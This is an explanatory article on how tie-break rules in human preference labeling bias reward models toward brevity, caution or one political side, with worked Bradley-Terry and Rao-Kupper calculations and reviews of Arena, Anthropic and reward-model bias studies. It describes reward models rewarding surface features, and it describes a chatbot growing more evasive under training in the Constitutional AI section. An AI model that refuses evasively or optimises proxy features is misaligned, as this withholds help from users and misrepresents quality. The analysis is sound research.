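A half label gives the same best-fitting gap as a coin flip. If the developer instead records the ties and trains with the Rao-Kupper formulas, the best-fitting gap is the true gap of 1.00, provided those formulas describe the raters correctly.

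Random tie-breaking does little damage. Liu and colleagues proved that under the Rao-Kupper model it always shrinks the learned gap between two answers' scores, by at most log((1 + theta²) / (2 × theta)). That limit is 0.08 points when theta is 1.5 and 0.51 when theta is 3. The better answer always keeps the higher score.

Dropping ties instead exaggerates the gap between answers, because it keeps only the comparisons in which raters perceived a large enough difference to choose. But it doesn't favor one kind of answer over another, and equal answers still get equal scores.

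A default moves the scores in one direction. If it favors short answers, a one-point lead appears to be 1.41 points when the short answer is better and 0.59 points when the long answer is better. A dataset contains both kinds of pair, so the errors can look small on average even though the reward model has learned to favor brevity.

When the better answer leads by less than log theta, a rule that counts ties as votes for the worse answer reverses the ranking. Suppose the better answer's true lead is 0.3 points, and of 100 raters, about 47 prefer it, 33 prefer the worse answer, and 20 see a tie. Under this rule, the worse answer wins 53 to 47, and the reward model scores it 0.1 points above the better one.

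The worse answer wins a majority whenever fewer than half of the raters actively prefer the better one, whether or not Rao and Kupper's assumptions hold. With a theta of 3, this can happen even when almost 50 percent prefer the better answer and about 10 percent prefer the worse one, because the other 40 percent see a tie.

### How an order of priority becomes a price

"Choose the shorter answer only if they are tied" sets an order of priority. Quality comes first, and no amount of brevity can make up for even a slight loss of quality. A reward model can't easily preserve this order, because it gives each answer a single number. With a theta of 1.5, that number is

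score = quality + 0.41 if the answer is short.

The reward model now gives extra points for brevity, and these can outweigh a difference in quality. Suppose a long answer with a useful caveat has a true score of 2.3, and a short answer without it has 2.0. The reward model gives the short answer 2.41 and the long one 2.3, so further training favors leaving out the caveat, even though the raters' instructions never allowed trading quality for brevity.

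A bonus preserves the intended order only if it is smaller than every difference in quality that matters. Quality can vary by tiny amounts, so a bonus large enough to break ties will also decide some pairs that aren't quite ties.

The default would leave all the clear labels alone if every rater drew the line between a tie and a real difference in the same place and never made a mistake, because no clear pair would then be labeled a tie. The reward model could then satisfy every label by making differences in quality very large compared with the bonus. But people were far less consistent than that in the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

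Developers can reduce the bonus by giving tie-broken labels less weight, as NVIDIA did for slight preferences in its loss function. If a clear win counts twice as much as a tie-broken one and equal pairs tie 20 percent of the time, the bonus falls from 0.41 to 0.22 points.

Developers can also leave the tie-break out of training. For example, a developer could record ties, train the reward model on quality alone, and have the chatbot write several answers to each prompt. Software would then pick the shortest answer whose score was within a small margin of the best. That answer could still score lower than the best one, but never by more than the margin, and the developer could change the margin without collecting new labels.

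### How further training amplifies the bonus

The effect of a 0.41-point bonus can be much larger once the developer trains a chatbot to raise its score, even though the bonus looks small next to a win rate of 60 percent.

Developers choose the strength, beta, of the penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot. For a given beta, Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal chatbot, meaning the one with the best possible balance of reward and penalty. It multiplies the starting chatbot's odds of writing answer 1 instead of answer 2 by

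e^((r1 − r2) / beta).

A bonus of log theta therefore multiplies the odds of the favored answer by theta^(1/beta). With a theta of 1.5 and a beta of 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58.

If the starting chatbot gives a one-line answer 1 time in 100 and an equally good full answer the other 99 times, the ideal chatbot gives the one-line answer about 37 percent of the time. Without the bonus, it would still do so 1 time in 100.

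Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, so reversing a ranking can greatly change what the chatbot writes. Suppose a long answer is better than a short one by 0.3 points, and the starting chatbot is equally likely to write either. A reward model with the true scores would lead the ideal chatbot to prefer the long answer by 20 to 1. A reward model trained under a default in favor of short answers would lead it to prefer the short one by almost 3 to 1.

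These figures depend heavily on beta. Chen and colleagues examined one translation system with a beta of 0.7, at which the same bonus would multiply the odds by only 1.8. Training also usually stops before it reaches the objective's optimum. The factor of 58 describes that optimum, so it doesn't predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

### How often people see ties

The size of the bonus depends on the tie rate among equal answers, which nobody seems to have published for reward model data. The closest figures come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and can vote for a tie.

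Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9 percent. For close pairs, in which the stronger chatbot won no more than 60 percent of the decided votes, the median was 21.1 percent. A tie rate of 21.1 percent corresponds to a theta of 1.53 and a bonus of 0.43 points. Only 34 pairs had enough votes for Lee's main analysis, and six of those were close, so the median for close pairs is probably based on very few pairs.

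Other counts are higher:

| Source | Votes counted | Share that were ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* | 1.37 million Arena votes | 20.4% |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* | Three datasets, 160,000 votes in total | 30–40% |
| Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* | Arena votes between unrelated chatbots | 35% |
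| Same study | Arena votes between versions or sizes of one model | 43–44% |

Some of the spread may come from votes that both answers are bad, which researchers can either count as ties or leave out.

The high tie rate for closely related models matters because reward models often learn from pairs of answers by the same chatbot. If 44 percent of equal pairs were ties, the bonus would be 0.94 points, more than twice the bonus at a 20 percent tie rate. However, Bakshi and colleagues found that when users chose a winner between related models, their votes were more one-sided than Bradley-Terry predicts. They leave open whether this pattern carries over to reward models.

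None of these rates measures theta directly. Two evenly matched chatbots can still write answers of very different quality to the same prompt. Under the Rao-Kupper model, ties are most common when the answers are equally good, so the tie rate for evenly matched chatbots should be somewhat lower than the rate for equally good answers. Arena users are also not trained raters, who might see more or fewer ties.

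AI judges can report far fewer ties. Liu and colleagues asked two language models from 2024 whether the answers in each pair of an Anthropic dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 called 847 tied (about 0.5 percent) and Qwen2 called 3,553 tied (about 2 percent). A default limited to ties would have changed few of either model's labels. But Qwen2 reported about four times as many ties as Llama 3, so the effect of a rule can depend heavily on which judge applies it.

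Lee also tested how the treatment of ties changes measured win rates. Lee ranked pairs of chatbots by the stronger one's lead and looked at the pair a tenth of the way up from the smallest lead. In that pair, the stronger chatbot's win rate was 63.3 percent when ties were dropped, 60.5 percent when they were split evenly, and 59.3 percent when every tie counted against the chatbot listed first. The chatbot listed first could be the stronger or the weaker one, so the last figure probably understates the effect of a default that always goes against the stronger one.

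### Experiments that trained on ties

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when tied pairs enter training as ordinary wins. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one counted as the winner. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

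Adding the tied pairs made results worse at nearly every level of drift from the starting model in two translation tasks and a summarization task. It also kept the model closer to its starting point. Labeling the same pairs as ties and using a loss based on Rao-Kupper or a similar model let the researchers include them without lowering quality.

So even a tie-break that picks the marginally better answer can do harm if training treats the result as a clear win. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about default rules. No raters helped select the translation pairs, and the winners of the tied pairs shared no feature such as brevity. Half of the translation pairs were ties, a larger share than in any of the Arena data.

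Chen and colleagues also note that the developers of Llama 3 trained with DPO only on pairs with a clear enough preference and discarded pairs with similar answers. This would remove much of a default's effect if raters marked their tie-broken choices as slight preferences. It wouldn't correct pairs in which a rater who knew about the default overstated a preference.

Liu and colleagues tried to repair data that had no tie labels. They calculated how much random tie-breaking would have shrunk each gap and adjusted the loss to compensate. With a very small language model, the adjustment raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred answers from the adjusted version to those from ordinary DPO in 56 and 54 percent of the comparisons in which they picked a winner.

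Liu and colleagues got these gains with a theta of 5, which they chose because it gave the best accuracy among the values they tried. At that value, raters would see a tie in two-thirds of equal pairs, well above the tie rates in Chatbot Arena. The adjustment may therefore have helped for reasons unrelated to ties, for instance by requiring a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers. They had no human labels that included ties, which they name as their main limitation.

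Their correction also wouldn't remove the bonus that a default adds. It stretches gaps in both directions by the same rule and leaves a gap of zero unchanged. A default gives equal answers a gap of log theta, which the correction would enlarge as if it were a real difference.

### Where the calculation may be wrong

The bonus equals log theta when raters who see a tie always obey the default. If only half of them obey and the rest choose at random, the bonus for a 20 percent tie rate falls from 0.41 to 0.20 points. Knowing about the rule may also lead raters to treat some slight preferences as ties. If this raises the tie rate among equal pairs from 20 to 30 percent, the bonus grows to 0.62 points.

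A fixed bonus also works best for features that an answer either has or lacks, such as a refusal, and length is a matter of degree. Suppose the dataset compares short, medium and long answers of equal quality, and the shorter one wins 60 percent of the time in every pairing. The reward model would need to score the shorter answer about 0.41 higher in each pair. No set of scores can do this, because the gaps between short and medium and between medium and long add up to a gap of about 0.81 between short and long.

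If each pairing is equally common, the best compromise is about 0.27 points for each step and 0.54 between short and long. The reward model then gives a larger bonus for a big difference in length than for a small one, though the size of the difference didn't matter under the raters' rule. It may also continue the pattern and reward answers shorter than any the raters saw.

Stopping training early can leave the reward model short of its best-fitting scores. This would shrink both the bonus for brevity and the score gaps due to quality. But length is easier to detect than factual accuracy, so the model may learn the bonus before it learns to recognize the better answer. If so, stopping early would make brevity more important relative to quality, even with a smaller bonus.

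When Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao-Kupper model to the Arena votes, it predicted wins reasonably well but ties poorly, with errors above 10 percent. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the errors on ties about a hundredfold. A single theta is therefore too simple, and a default would probably give some kinds of answer a larger bonus than others.

The chance of a tie also depends on the prompt. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts in 3,000 Arena votes. Ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones, while the most subjective prompts were more likely to produce a winner. If equal pairs tied 20 percent of the time in general and 27 percent of the time on easy prompts, the bonus would be 0.41 points in general and 0.55 on easy prompts.

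Tang and colleagues found almost no link between ties and how close the two chatbots' overall ratings were, but Lee found that pairs with larger gaps had markedly fewer ties. The Rao-Kupper model can fit both results because it concerns the gap between two answers, and a strong chatbot and a weak one will often give equally good answers to an easy question.

Davidson's rival model, published in 1970, gives a bonus that varies with the gap between the two answers. It assumes that ties don't affect the odds between the answers among raters who choose a winner, so dropping ties leaves the true gap unchanged. If equal pairs tie 20 percent of the time, a default still gives a bonus of 0.41 points on those pairs. But the bonus is 0.26 when the favored answer is better by a point and 0.60 when it is worse by a point, so a default against the better answer does even more damage than under Rao and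 Kupper's model. The fixed size of the bonus therefore depends on Rao and Kupper's assumptions, but a default affects clear pairs under both models.

Both models also assume that raters become more decisive as the gap between the answers grows. This is reasonable for ties but often wrong for doubt. A rater who knows nothing about tax law may be just as unsure about a badly wrong answer as about a slightly wrong one. Suppose a fifth of raters can't judge a pair and a default assigns all their labels to the worse answer, while the others choose as Bradley-Terry predicts. If the better answer leads by three points, the reward model learns a gap of only 1.16 points. However large the true gap is, the better answer can't win more than 80 percent of the labels, so the learned gap can't exceed 1.39 points.

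## How far defaults move ratings and reward models on contested topics

Although a rule such as "if unsure, choose the safer answer" mentions no policy or party, it can train a reward model to favor one side of a political dispute if that side's answers look safer more often. The two sides' answers can differ just as much in length and hedging. OpenAI told reviewers in its 2022 guidelines not to favor any political group, but a rater could sincerely follow that instruction and still produce slanted labels because of a tie-break rule.

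### How a rule that names no policy can favor one

In an example with invented numbers, raters compare pairs of answers to the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" In every pair, one answer argues for side A and the other for side B, and the two are equally good. Raters see a tie in half the pairs, and in the other half they choose each side equally often. Among the ties, side A's answer looks safer in 60 percent and side B's in 20 percent. In the remaining 20 percent neither looks safer, so the raters toss a coin.

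Out of 100 pairs, raters decide 50 on quality, and side A wins 25 of those. Of the 50 ties, side A wins 30 because it looks safer and 5 by coin toss. Its 60 total wins give a best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap of log(60/40), or 0.41 points, although the raters as a group preferred neither side.

More generally, let t be the share of pairs that are ties, and let d be the share of ties in which side A looks safer minus the share in which side B does. Then

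side A's win rate = 1/2 + (t × d) / 2.

If side A always looks safer, d is 1 and the gap equals the log theta bonus from Rao and Kupper's model. If each side looks safer equally often, d is 0 and the rule favors neither side, however many ties there are.

| Share of pairs that are ties | Side A's lead in looking safer (d) | Side A's win rate | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 51% | 0.04 |
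| 20% | 40 percentage points | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 10 percentage points | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 40 percentage points | 60% | 0.41 |

A default has little effect unless ties are common and the feature it uses to break them appears much more often on one side. But further training against the reward model can amplify even a small gap in reward between the sides. With a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.16 in favor of side A multiplies the optimal chatbot's odds of arguing for side A by about five.

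The side that benefits depends on the default. A rule favoring brevity helps the side whose case takes fewer words to make, and a rule favoring hedging helps the side whose answers carry more caveats. There seems to be no published count of how often each side of a policy dispute looks safer, shorter or more hedged, so d is unknown for the minimum wage debate.

The result also depends on whether the reward model learns to favor side A or just safe-looking text. Suppose the 60-20-20 split holds for all pairs, including those with a clear winner. When one answer looks safer, it wins all the ties and half of the rest, or 75 percent of the labels. A reward model that detects this feature perfectly would add 1.10 points for looking safe, whichever side the answer takes. A chatbot could then argue for side B and still get those points by sounding careful. If position is easier to detect than tone,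 the reward model may penalize side B however carefully the answer is worded.

The default could affect answers about the minimum wage even if no rater saw a question about wages. Raters who choose the safer answer on medical questions train the reward model to score cautious language higher, and it may do the same on economics questions.

### Whether raters are in doubt more often on contested topics

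The little evidence there is suggests that ties are less common on contested topics. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Tang and colleagues examined, subjective prompts were more likely to produce a winner, perhaps because someone with firm views on a topic such as the minimum wage finds it easy to choose between two answers about it. But Arena voters couldn't record doubt separately from a tie, so raters may well still be in doubt more often on contested topics.

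How often raters are in doubt also depends on the rating format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. The raters scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 5, and on another occasion compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of choosing neither. When comparing pairs, they had no clear preference in 20 percent of cases.

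Dsouza and Kovatchev then converted the single ratings into preferences. The same person's two labels for a pair matched only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different people agreed in the paired format (59 percent). The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format and overlapped by only 25 percent. A developer who redesigns the form could therefore change which pairs a default decides, even if the raters and answers stay the same.

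### What reward models do when raters split

Raters on a contested topic can disagree even when none of them is in doubt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair. Raters disagreed on the better answer in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which every rater recorded a tie or only a slight preference.

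Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disagreements and concluded that most came from differences in taste or in how raters read the prompt. Length contributed to 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. In 20 percent of the MultiPref sample, raters disagreed about two ways of declining a request or rejecting its premise. Brevity and safety defaults therefore concern some of the features that raters disagree about.

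A brevity default applies only when a rater has no clear preference. If two raters prefer the long answer, two prefer the short one, and a fifth is unsure, the default gives the short answer a 3–2 majority. A developer who keeps only the majority vote can't distinguish that label from a unanimous one.

Majority voting can also enlarge the bias. In the minimum-wage example, suppose that five raters label every pair, that each independently sees a tie half the time, and that the 60-20-20 split again holds for all pairs. Side A then wins 60 percent of the individual votes but wins the majority vote on about 66 percent of pairs, which increases the learned gap from 0.41 to 0.66 points.

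Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were nearly as decisive on split pairs as on agreed ones. One model learned to predict the combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5:

| How raters judged the pair | Average gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
| They agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| They had strong, opposite preferences | 1.34 |
| Most of them saw a tie | 0.86 |

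A chatbot trained with this model would get a large reward for choosing one side of a dispute, even if the raters were divided about it.

Training on every individual vote made a Bradley-Terry model less certain. With majority labels from MultiPref, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 79 percent chance of winning on agreed pairs and a 66 percent chance on ties. With individual votes, these figures fell to 67 and 58 percent, where 50 percent is the lowest possible. But the model's predictions for split pairs were still similar to those for agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, which could help developers find pairs where a few doubtful raters might decide the label.

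A default may have more influence when labels conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when a dataset mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. If raters' opinions about the minimum wage cancel out but a tie-break rule always favors the more cautious response, caution may be the clearest pattern left in the labels.

Reward models can also rely on surface features more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), trained models favored a set of surface features that people slightly disliked. The average correlation between these features and preferences was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The study links this to training data in which the features were unevenly divided between chosen and rejected answers. A default would create the same kind of imbalance.

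### When Anthropic told raters to prefer less evasive answers

The closest thing to a published experiment on a default rule is a change Anthropic made to its tests in 2022. That year, it published two papers comparing a chatbot trained only on helpfulness labels with one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

Both papers used the same basic test design. A crowdworker wrote one side of a conversation, and at every step chose between replies from two chatbots. In the harmlessness tests, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. The researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, which work like Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale.

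For their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge harm alone. For *Constitutional AI*, they added a default against caution by telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons between 24 versions of their chatbots. The helpful-and-harmless chatbot still scored higher on harmlessness than the helpful-only one, but its lead was much smaller than in the earlier paper. They believe the new instruction narrowed the gap by lowering the score of the helpful-and-harmless chatbot, which was evasive, and raising the score of the helpful-only one.

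This could happen without any change in the chatbots. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons, the helpful-and-harmless chatbot is less harmful in 40 and the two are equally harmless in 60. If raters choose its refusals in 40 of those 60 cases, it wins 80 comparisons. If the new rule reduces those 40 choices to 15, it wins 55, and the gap between the chatbots falls from 1.39 to 0.20 Bradley-Terry points.

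But changes other than the instruction could also have narrowed the gap. Anthropic recruited workers mostly through the online labor platforms Upwork and MTurk for the earlier paper, and used workers from Surge AI for the new tests. The later chatbots also started from improved language models and skipped a preparatory training step.

Another result doesn't depend on comparing papers. During training, the helpful-and-harmless chatbot's harmlessness score from raters using the new rule eventually began to fall. Bai and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was becoming more evasive. They also had a separate model estimate how harmful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4, and those estimates fell as training went on. Together, the two trends are what one would expect if raters were penalizing evasion.

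This is better evidence that the rule mattered, since both measures tracked the same chatbot. It isn't conclusive, because the harm estimates came from only 64 hand-picked prompts and from a model trained on other ratings.

Together, the two results make it likely that a default can noticeably change ratings. They don't show how it affects a reward model, because Anthropic applied the new rule only to the tests. The reward model for the helpful-and-harmless chatbot was trained on the older labels, which Bai and colleagues think rewarded evasiveness. The tests also used prompts meant to provoke harm, so they don't show how raters would treat two reasonable answers about the minimum wage.

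### Which way reward models lean politically

Researchers have measured political leanings in finished reward models, though without knowing what default rules shaped the labels. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had a chatbot write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

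The lean varied by topic. Adding each topic's coefficient to the overall effect in the researchers' regression gives the following differences, where a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Public reward models | Reward models trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
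| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Reward models can use different scales, so the two columns aren't directly comparable with each other or with the 0.41-point gap in the invented example. But the signs can be compared. The public models favored the left-leaning position on the minimum wage and slightly favored the right-leaning one on taxes, a difference that a single left-right score would hide.

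In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven public reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion polls. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the responses of 60 demographic groups. The scores were closest to the responses of people from the American South with less formal education, and matched those of people with more extreme political ideologies less well.

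OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model and UltraRM appear in both studies. They favored left-leaning statements in one, but in the other they belong to a group of reward models that best matched Southerners with little formal education. Both findings can be true because a reward model that gives similar scores to every poll answer will resemble people whose opinions are evenly spread, even if it consistently favors the left-leaning statement in a matched pair. A developer testing whether a default has shifted a reward model should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results.

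Both studies examined models from 2024 or earlier, so neither indicates how the reward models behind current chatbots lean.

### Pretraining, truthfulness data and the rater pool

A political lean could come from several sources other than a default rule. One is pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text before it is turned into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The same developer had trained two of these, one on each base model, with the same preference data. When the researchers asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love".

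Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma versions did, and words about relationships lower. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In another experiment, training on more than 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

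This is strong evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values. It is weaker evidence about politics, because preferring "freedom" to "love" doesn't place a model on the left or the right. Fulay and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which language models moved left after this kind of training. If so, pretraining alone can't explain the left-leaning scores.

Training for truthfulness is another possible source of political lean in reward models. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets and three sizes of language model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave left-leaning political statements higher scores on average, even though the researchers had removed the few political examples they found. They also tested whether simple word patterns could explain the lean, but this seemed likely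 for only one dataset.

Truthfulness training is a poor explanation for the public reward models' lean on the minimum wage, though, because the reward models trained for truthfulness had almost no lean on that topic. Something else probably contributed, such as the public models' preference labels or the language models they started from.

The same experiment is also the best evidence that labels with no political content can create a political lean. Perhaps the language models had already learned to associate accurate-sounding text with one side, and truthfulness training rewarded that association. A safety or hedging default could work the same way. It would reward cautious text, and pretraining would determine which political positions the model treated as cautious.

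The raters' own politics may also affect the labels. But no published study seems to have had different groups of raters label the same political answers and then compared the resulting reward models. Anthropic's tests can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the instructions, because both changed at the same time.

Defaults may still contribute, but because these other explanations are possible, nobody can infer a tie-break rule's effect from a finished reward model's political leaning.

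### Experiments that change the reward or the instructions

A reward that favors one side can change what a chatbot writes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate scores for behaviors such as overstating certainty or arguing for liberal or conservative positions. They then raised the weight on arguing for conservative positions and lowered the weight on arguing for liberal ones by the same amount.

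Each language model was trained on the highest-scoring answer to each question, chosen from a fixed set. The questions, candidate answers and training method stayed the same for every setting of the weights. All three models became more conservative as the weight increased, even on political topics left out of training.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rewards built from named behaviors reproduced much less of it. This suggests that bias in the labels can persist through training, and that developers can limit it by restricting what the reward model may learn. However, they set the political weights directly, so their experiment doesn't show how much bias a tie-break rule would produce.

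Studies that vary rater instructions leave the same gap. He and colleagues wrote six prompts for AI raters, none with a tie-break rule, and tested the resulting chatbots on skills such as coding and math. All six versions used the same questions and the same number of pairs, but the researchers picked the pairs based on the scores, so different prompts could lead to different pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes relabeling the same pairs by several methods and counting potentially controversial preferences separately, but the comparison measures agreement with the original human labels.

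There are also reasons to expect a small effect. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven experts spend about a year creating training data based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Training on model answers that the experts had written or approved made a clear difference, with experts preferring the new chatbot in 51.3 percent of blind judgments and the original in 14.4 percent.

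Adding about 5,400 preference pairs did much less. Experts preferred the resulting chatbot 28.0 percent of the time and the version without the pairs 20.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels all reflected a detailed set of principles, but the first round of training had already taught the chatbot many of them, and 150 test questions can't reliably detect a small change. Still, a rule that applies only to doubtful labels may have even less effect.

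### How to isolate a tie-break rule

No published study seems to have varied a tie-break rule on the same pairs and then retrained the reward model. To do this for a safety default, a researcher could randomly split raters into two groups and show both groups the same pairs of answers on contested topics. One group would record ties and doubt, while the other would choose the safer answer whenever they were unsure.

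The researcher could make two sets of labels from the group that records ties. One would keep the ties as half labels. In the other, software would assign each tie to the answer that independent judges consider safer. Comparing the two sets would isolate the effect of reassigning ties. Comparing the second set with the labels from the group that knew the rule would show whether knowing the rule makes raters call more pairs ties.

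The researcher would then train a reward model on each set of labels and score matched political statements, including some on topics not in the training data. Every comparison should start from the same language model, and the researcher should repeat the whole experiment with another, given how much the choice of model mattered in Christian and colleagues' work. A version that gives ties to the less safe answer would be a useful check, because the political shift should reverse if the tie rule caused it.

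The labeling stage needn't be large if the effect is as strong as in the minimum-wage example. Nearly 400 independent labels per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 60 percent win rate from 50 percent. Distinguishing 54 percent from 50 percent would take about 2,400 per group. Training the reward models would take many more pairs. Christian and colleagues used between 13,000 and 106,000.

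Researchers could try part of this with existing data. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four individual judgments, and raters could mark ties. A researcher could assign those ties to the shorter answer, the longer answer or neither, then train a reward model on each version. Comparing the models would show how much reassigning real ties changes a reward model's preference for length. It wouldn't show how raters behave when they know the rule, and the dataset may contain too few contested questions to measure a political shift.

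## Whether any default is neutral

People use "neutral" in at least three senses, so even a precise measurement of a default's political effect wouldn't settle whether the default is neutral.

- A procedure is neutral if it treats both answers alike, so that the result switches when every rater switches sides.
- An outcome is neutral if the default leaves the chatbot's spread of views as it was before training.
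- A default is neutral between people if opposing groups accept it equally.

A default can meet one of these standards and fail another. A coin toss treats both answers alike, but it may seem reckless to someone who thinks a harmful answer is far worse than a refusal.

### May's theorem and the even split

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets four conditions:

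- Every possible set of votes has a result, which can be a win for either option or a tie.
- All voters count alike, so only the number of votes matters.
- Both options count alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- If the result is a tie or a win for one option, and a voter then moves toward that option, it wins.

Suppose two raters prefer answer A and two prefer answer B. If all four switch sides, each answer still has two votes. If the rule treats all raters equally, the result must stay the same, but if it also treats both answers equally, the result must switch. Only a tie satisfies both. A fixed rule that always names a winner must therefore favor one of the raters, for example by giving the most senior a casting vote, or one of the answers, for example by choosing the shorter one.

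The same argument applies to a single rater who sees a tie. Reversing "no preference" still gives "no preference", so any rule that turns it into a win for the shorter answer treats the two answers differently. Showing the answers in random order doesn't help, because the shorter one still wins every tie.

A developer can avoid even splits by using an odd number of raters and making each of them choose. Majority rule then always produces a winner and meets all of May's conditions. But a rater who sees a tie still has to pick a side, so the bias may already be in the votes.

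A coin toss restores the symmetry by giving each answer an equal chance, though each label still marks one answer as the winner. On a rare topic, there may be too few tosses for the results to balance. If a dataset has only ten tied pairs on a local tax, each with one answer for the tax and one against, there is a 34 percent chance that one side wins at least seven of them. A half label avoids this imbalance because it gives both answers equal credit in every pair.

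May's theorem is about counting votes and doesn't show that an uneven rule is unfair. In many legislatures, a motion fails on a tied vote, which favors existing law, and people can accept this because they see a reason to require a majority for change. There is also a reason for the safety default if a harmful answer is worse than a needless refusal. Equal treatment doesn't guarantee a good label either. If raters who know nothing about vaccines mark a tie between a true answer and a false one, a half label rewards the false answer as much as the true one.

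May's theorem also does not cover political neutrality. A default that favors the shorter answer breaks May's neutrality condition on every tied pair, but it gives neither side of a political dispute more wins if each side has the shorter answer equally often.

### Equal labels and a chatbot that already leans

Suppose a starting chatbot argues for side A of a dispute 80 percent of the time and for side B 20 percent of the time, and raters see a tie whenever they compare the two. Half labels train the reward model to score both sides equally. A reward gap of zero leaves the starting odds unchanged, so the ideal chatbot still argues for side A 80 percent of the time.

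This is neutral if neutrality means leaving the spread of views unchanged. But a supporter of side B could fairly complain that the labels preserve a four-to-one lead that no rater chose.

Removing the lead would require uneven labels. With a drift penalty (beta) of 0.1, the reward model would have to score side B about 0.14 points higher, which corresponds to side B winning 53.5 percent of the labels. So when the starting chatbot leans toward one side, a developer can't have both even labels and an even split in what the chatbot writes. An even split may not be the right target either, since public opinion may be divided 70 to 30, or the evidence may favor one side.

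Dropping tied pairs can make a chatbot favor one side even more. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they start from. Suppose a reward model begins with a 0.2-point preference for side A. Labeling enough ties as 0.5 would remove that preference, but dropping them would leave it in place. With a beta of 0.1, it would raise the chatbot's share of arguments for side A from 80 to 97 percent at the optimum.

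Filtering also changes which topics the reward model learns about. If four raters judge each pair and the developer drops every two-to-two split, a pair on which 90 percent of people agree has about a 5 percent chance of being removed. A pair on which opinion is evenly divided has a 37.5 percent chance, almost eight times as high.

The contested pairs that remain are also misleading. In this example, half of all evenly divided pairs are labeled three to one and another eighth unanimously, only because of which four people labeled them. A reward model trained on the majority label learns to prefer one response in each of these pairs.

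Dropping only the ties that a single rater marks may have the opposite effect. Tang and colleagues found fewer ties on subjective prompts in Chatbot Arena, so removing them could increase the share of contested topics in the data. A developer needs to know whether a pair is missing because raters had no preference or because they disagreed.

### Rules that opposing groups both accept

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried to find rules for a chatbot that opposing groups would both support. They asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals, with an option to pass or say they were unsure. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each rule a score:

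score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. If 90 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 support a rule, it has 73 percent support overall but a score of only 0.36. A rule with 70 percent support in each group has slightly less support overall but a score of 0.49. The researchers kept rules with scores above about 0.72, which requires roughly 85 percent support in each group if support is equal.

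The score also deals with a weakness in defining neutrality as equal acceptance. A rule that only 20 percent of each group supports is equally acceptable to both, but it scores 0.04.

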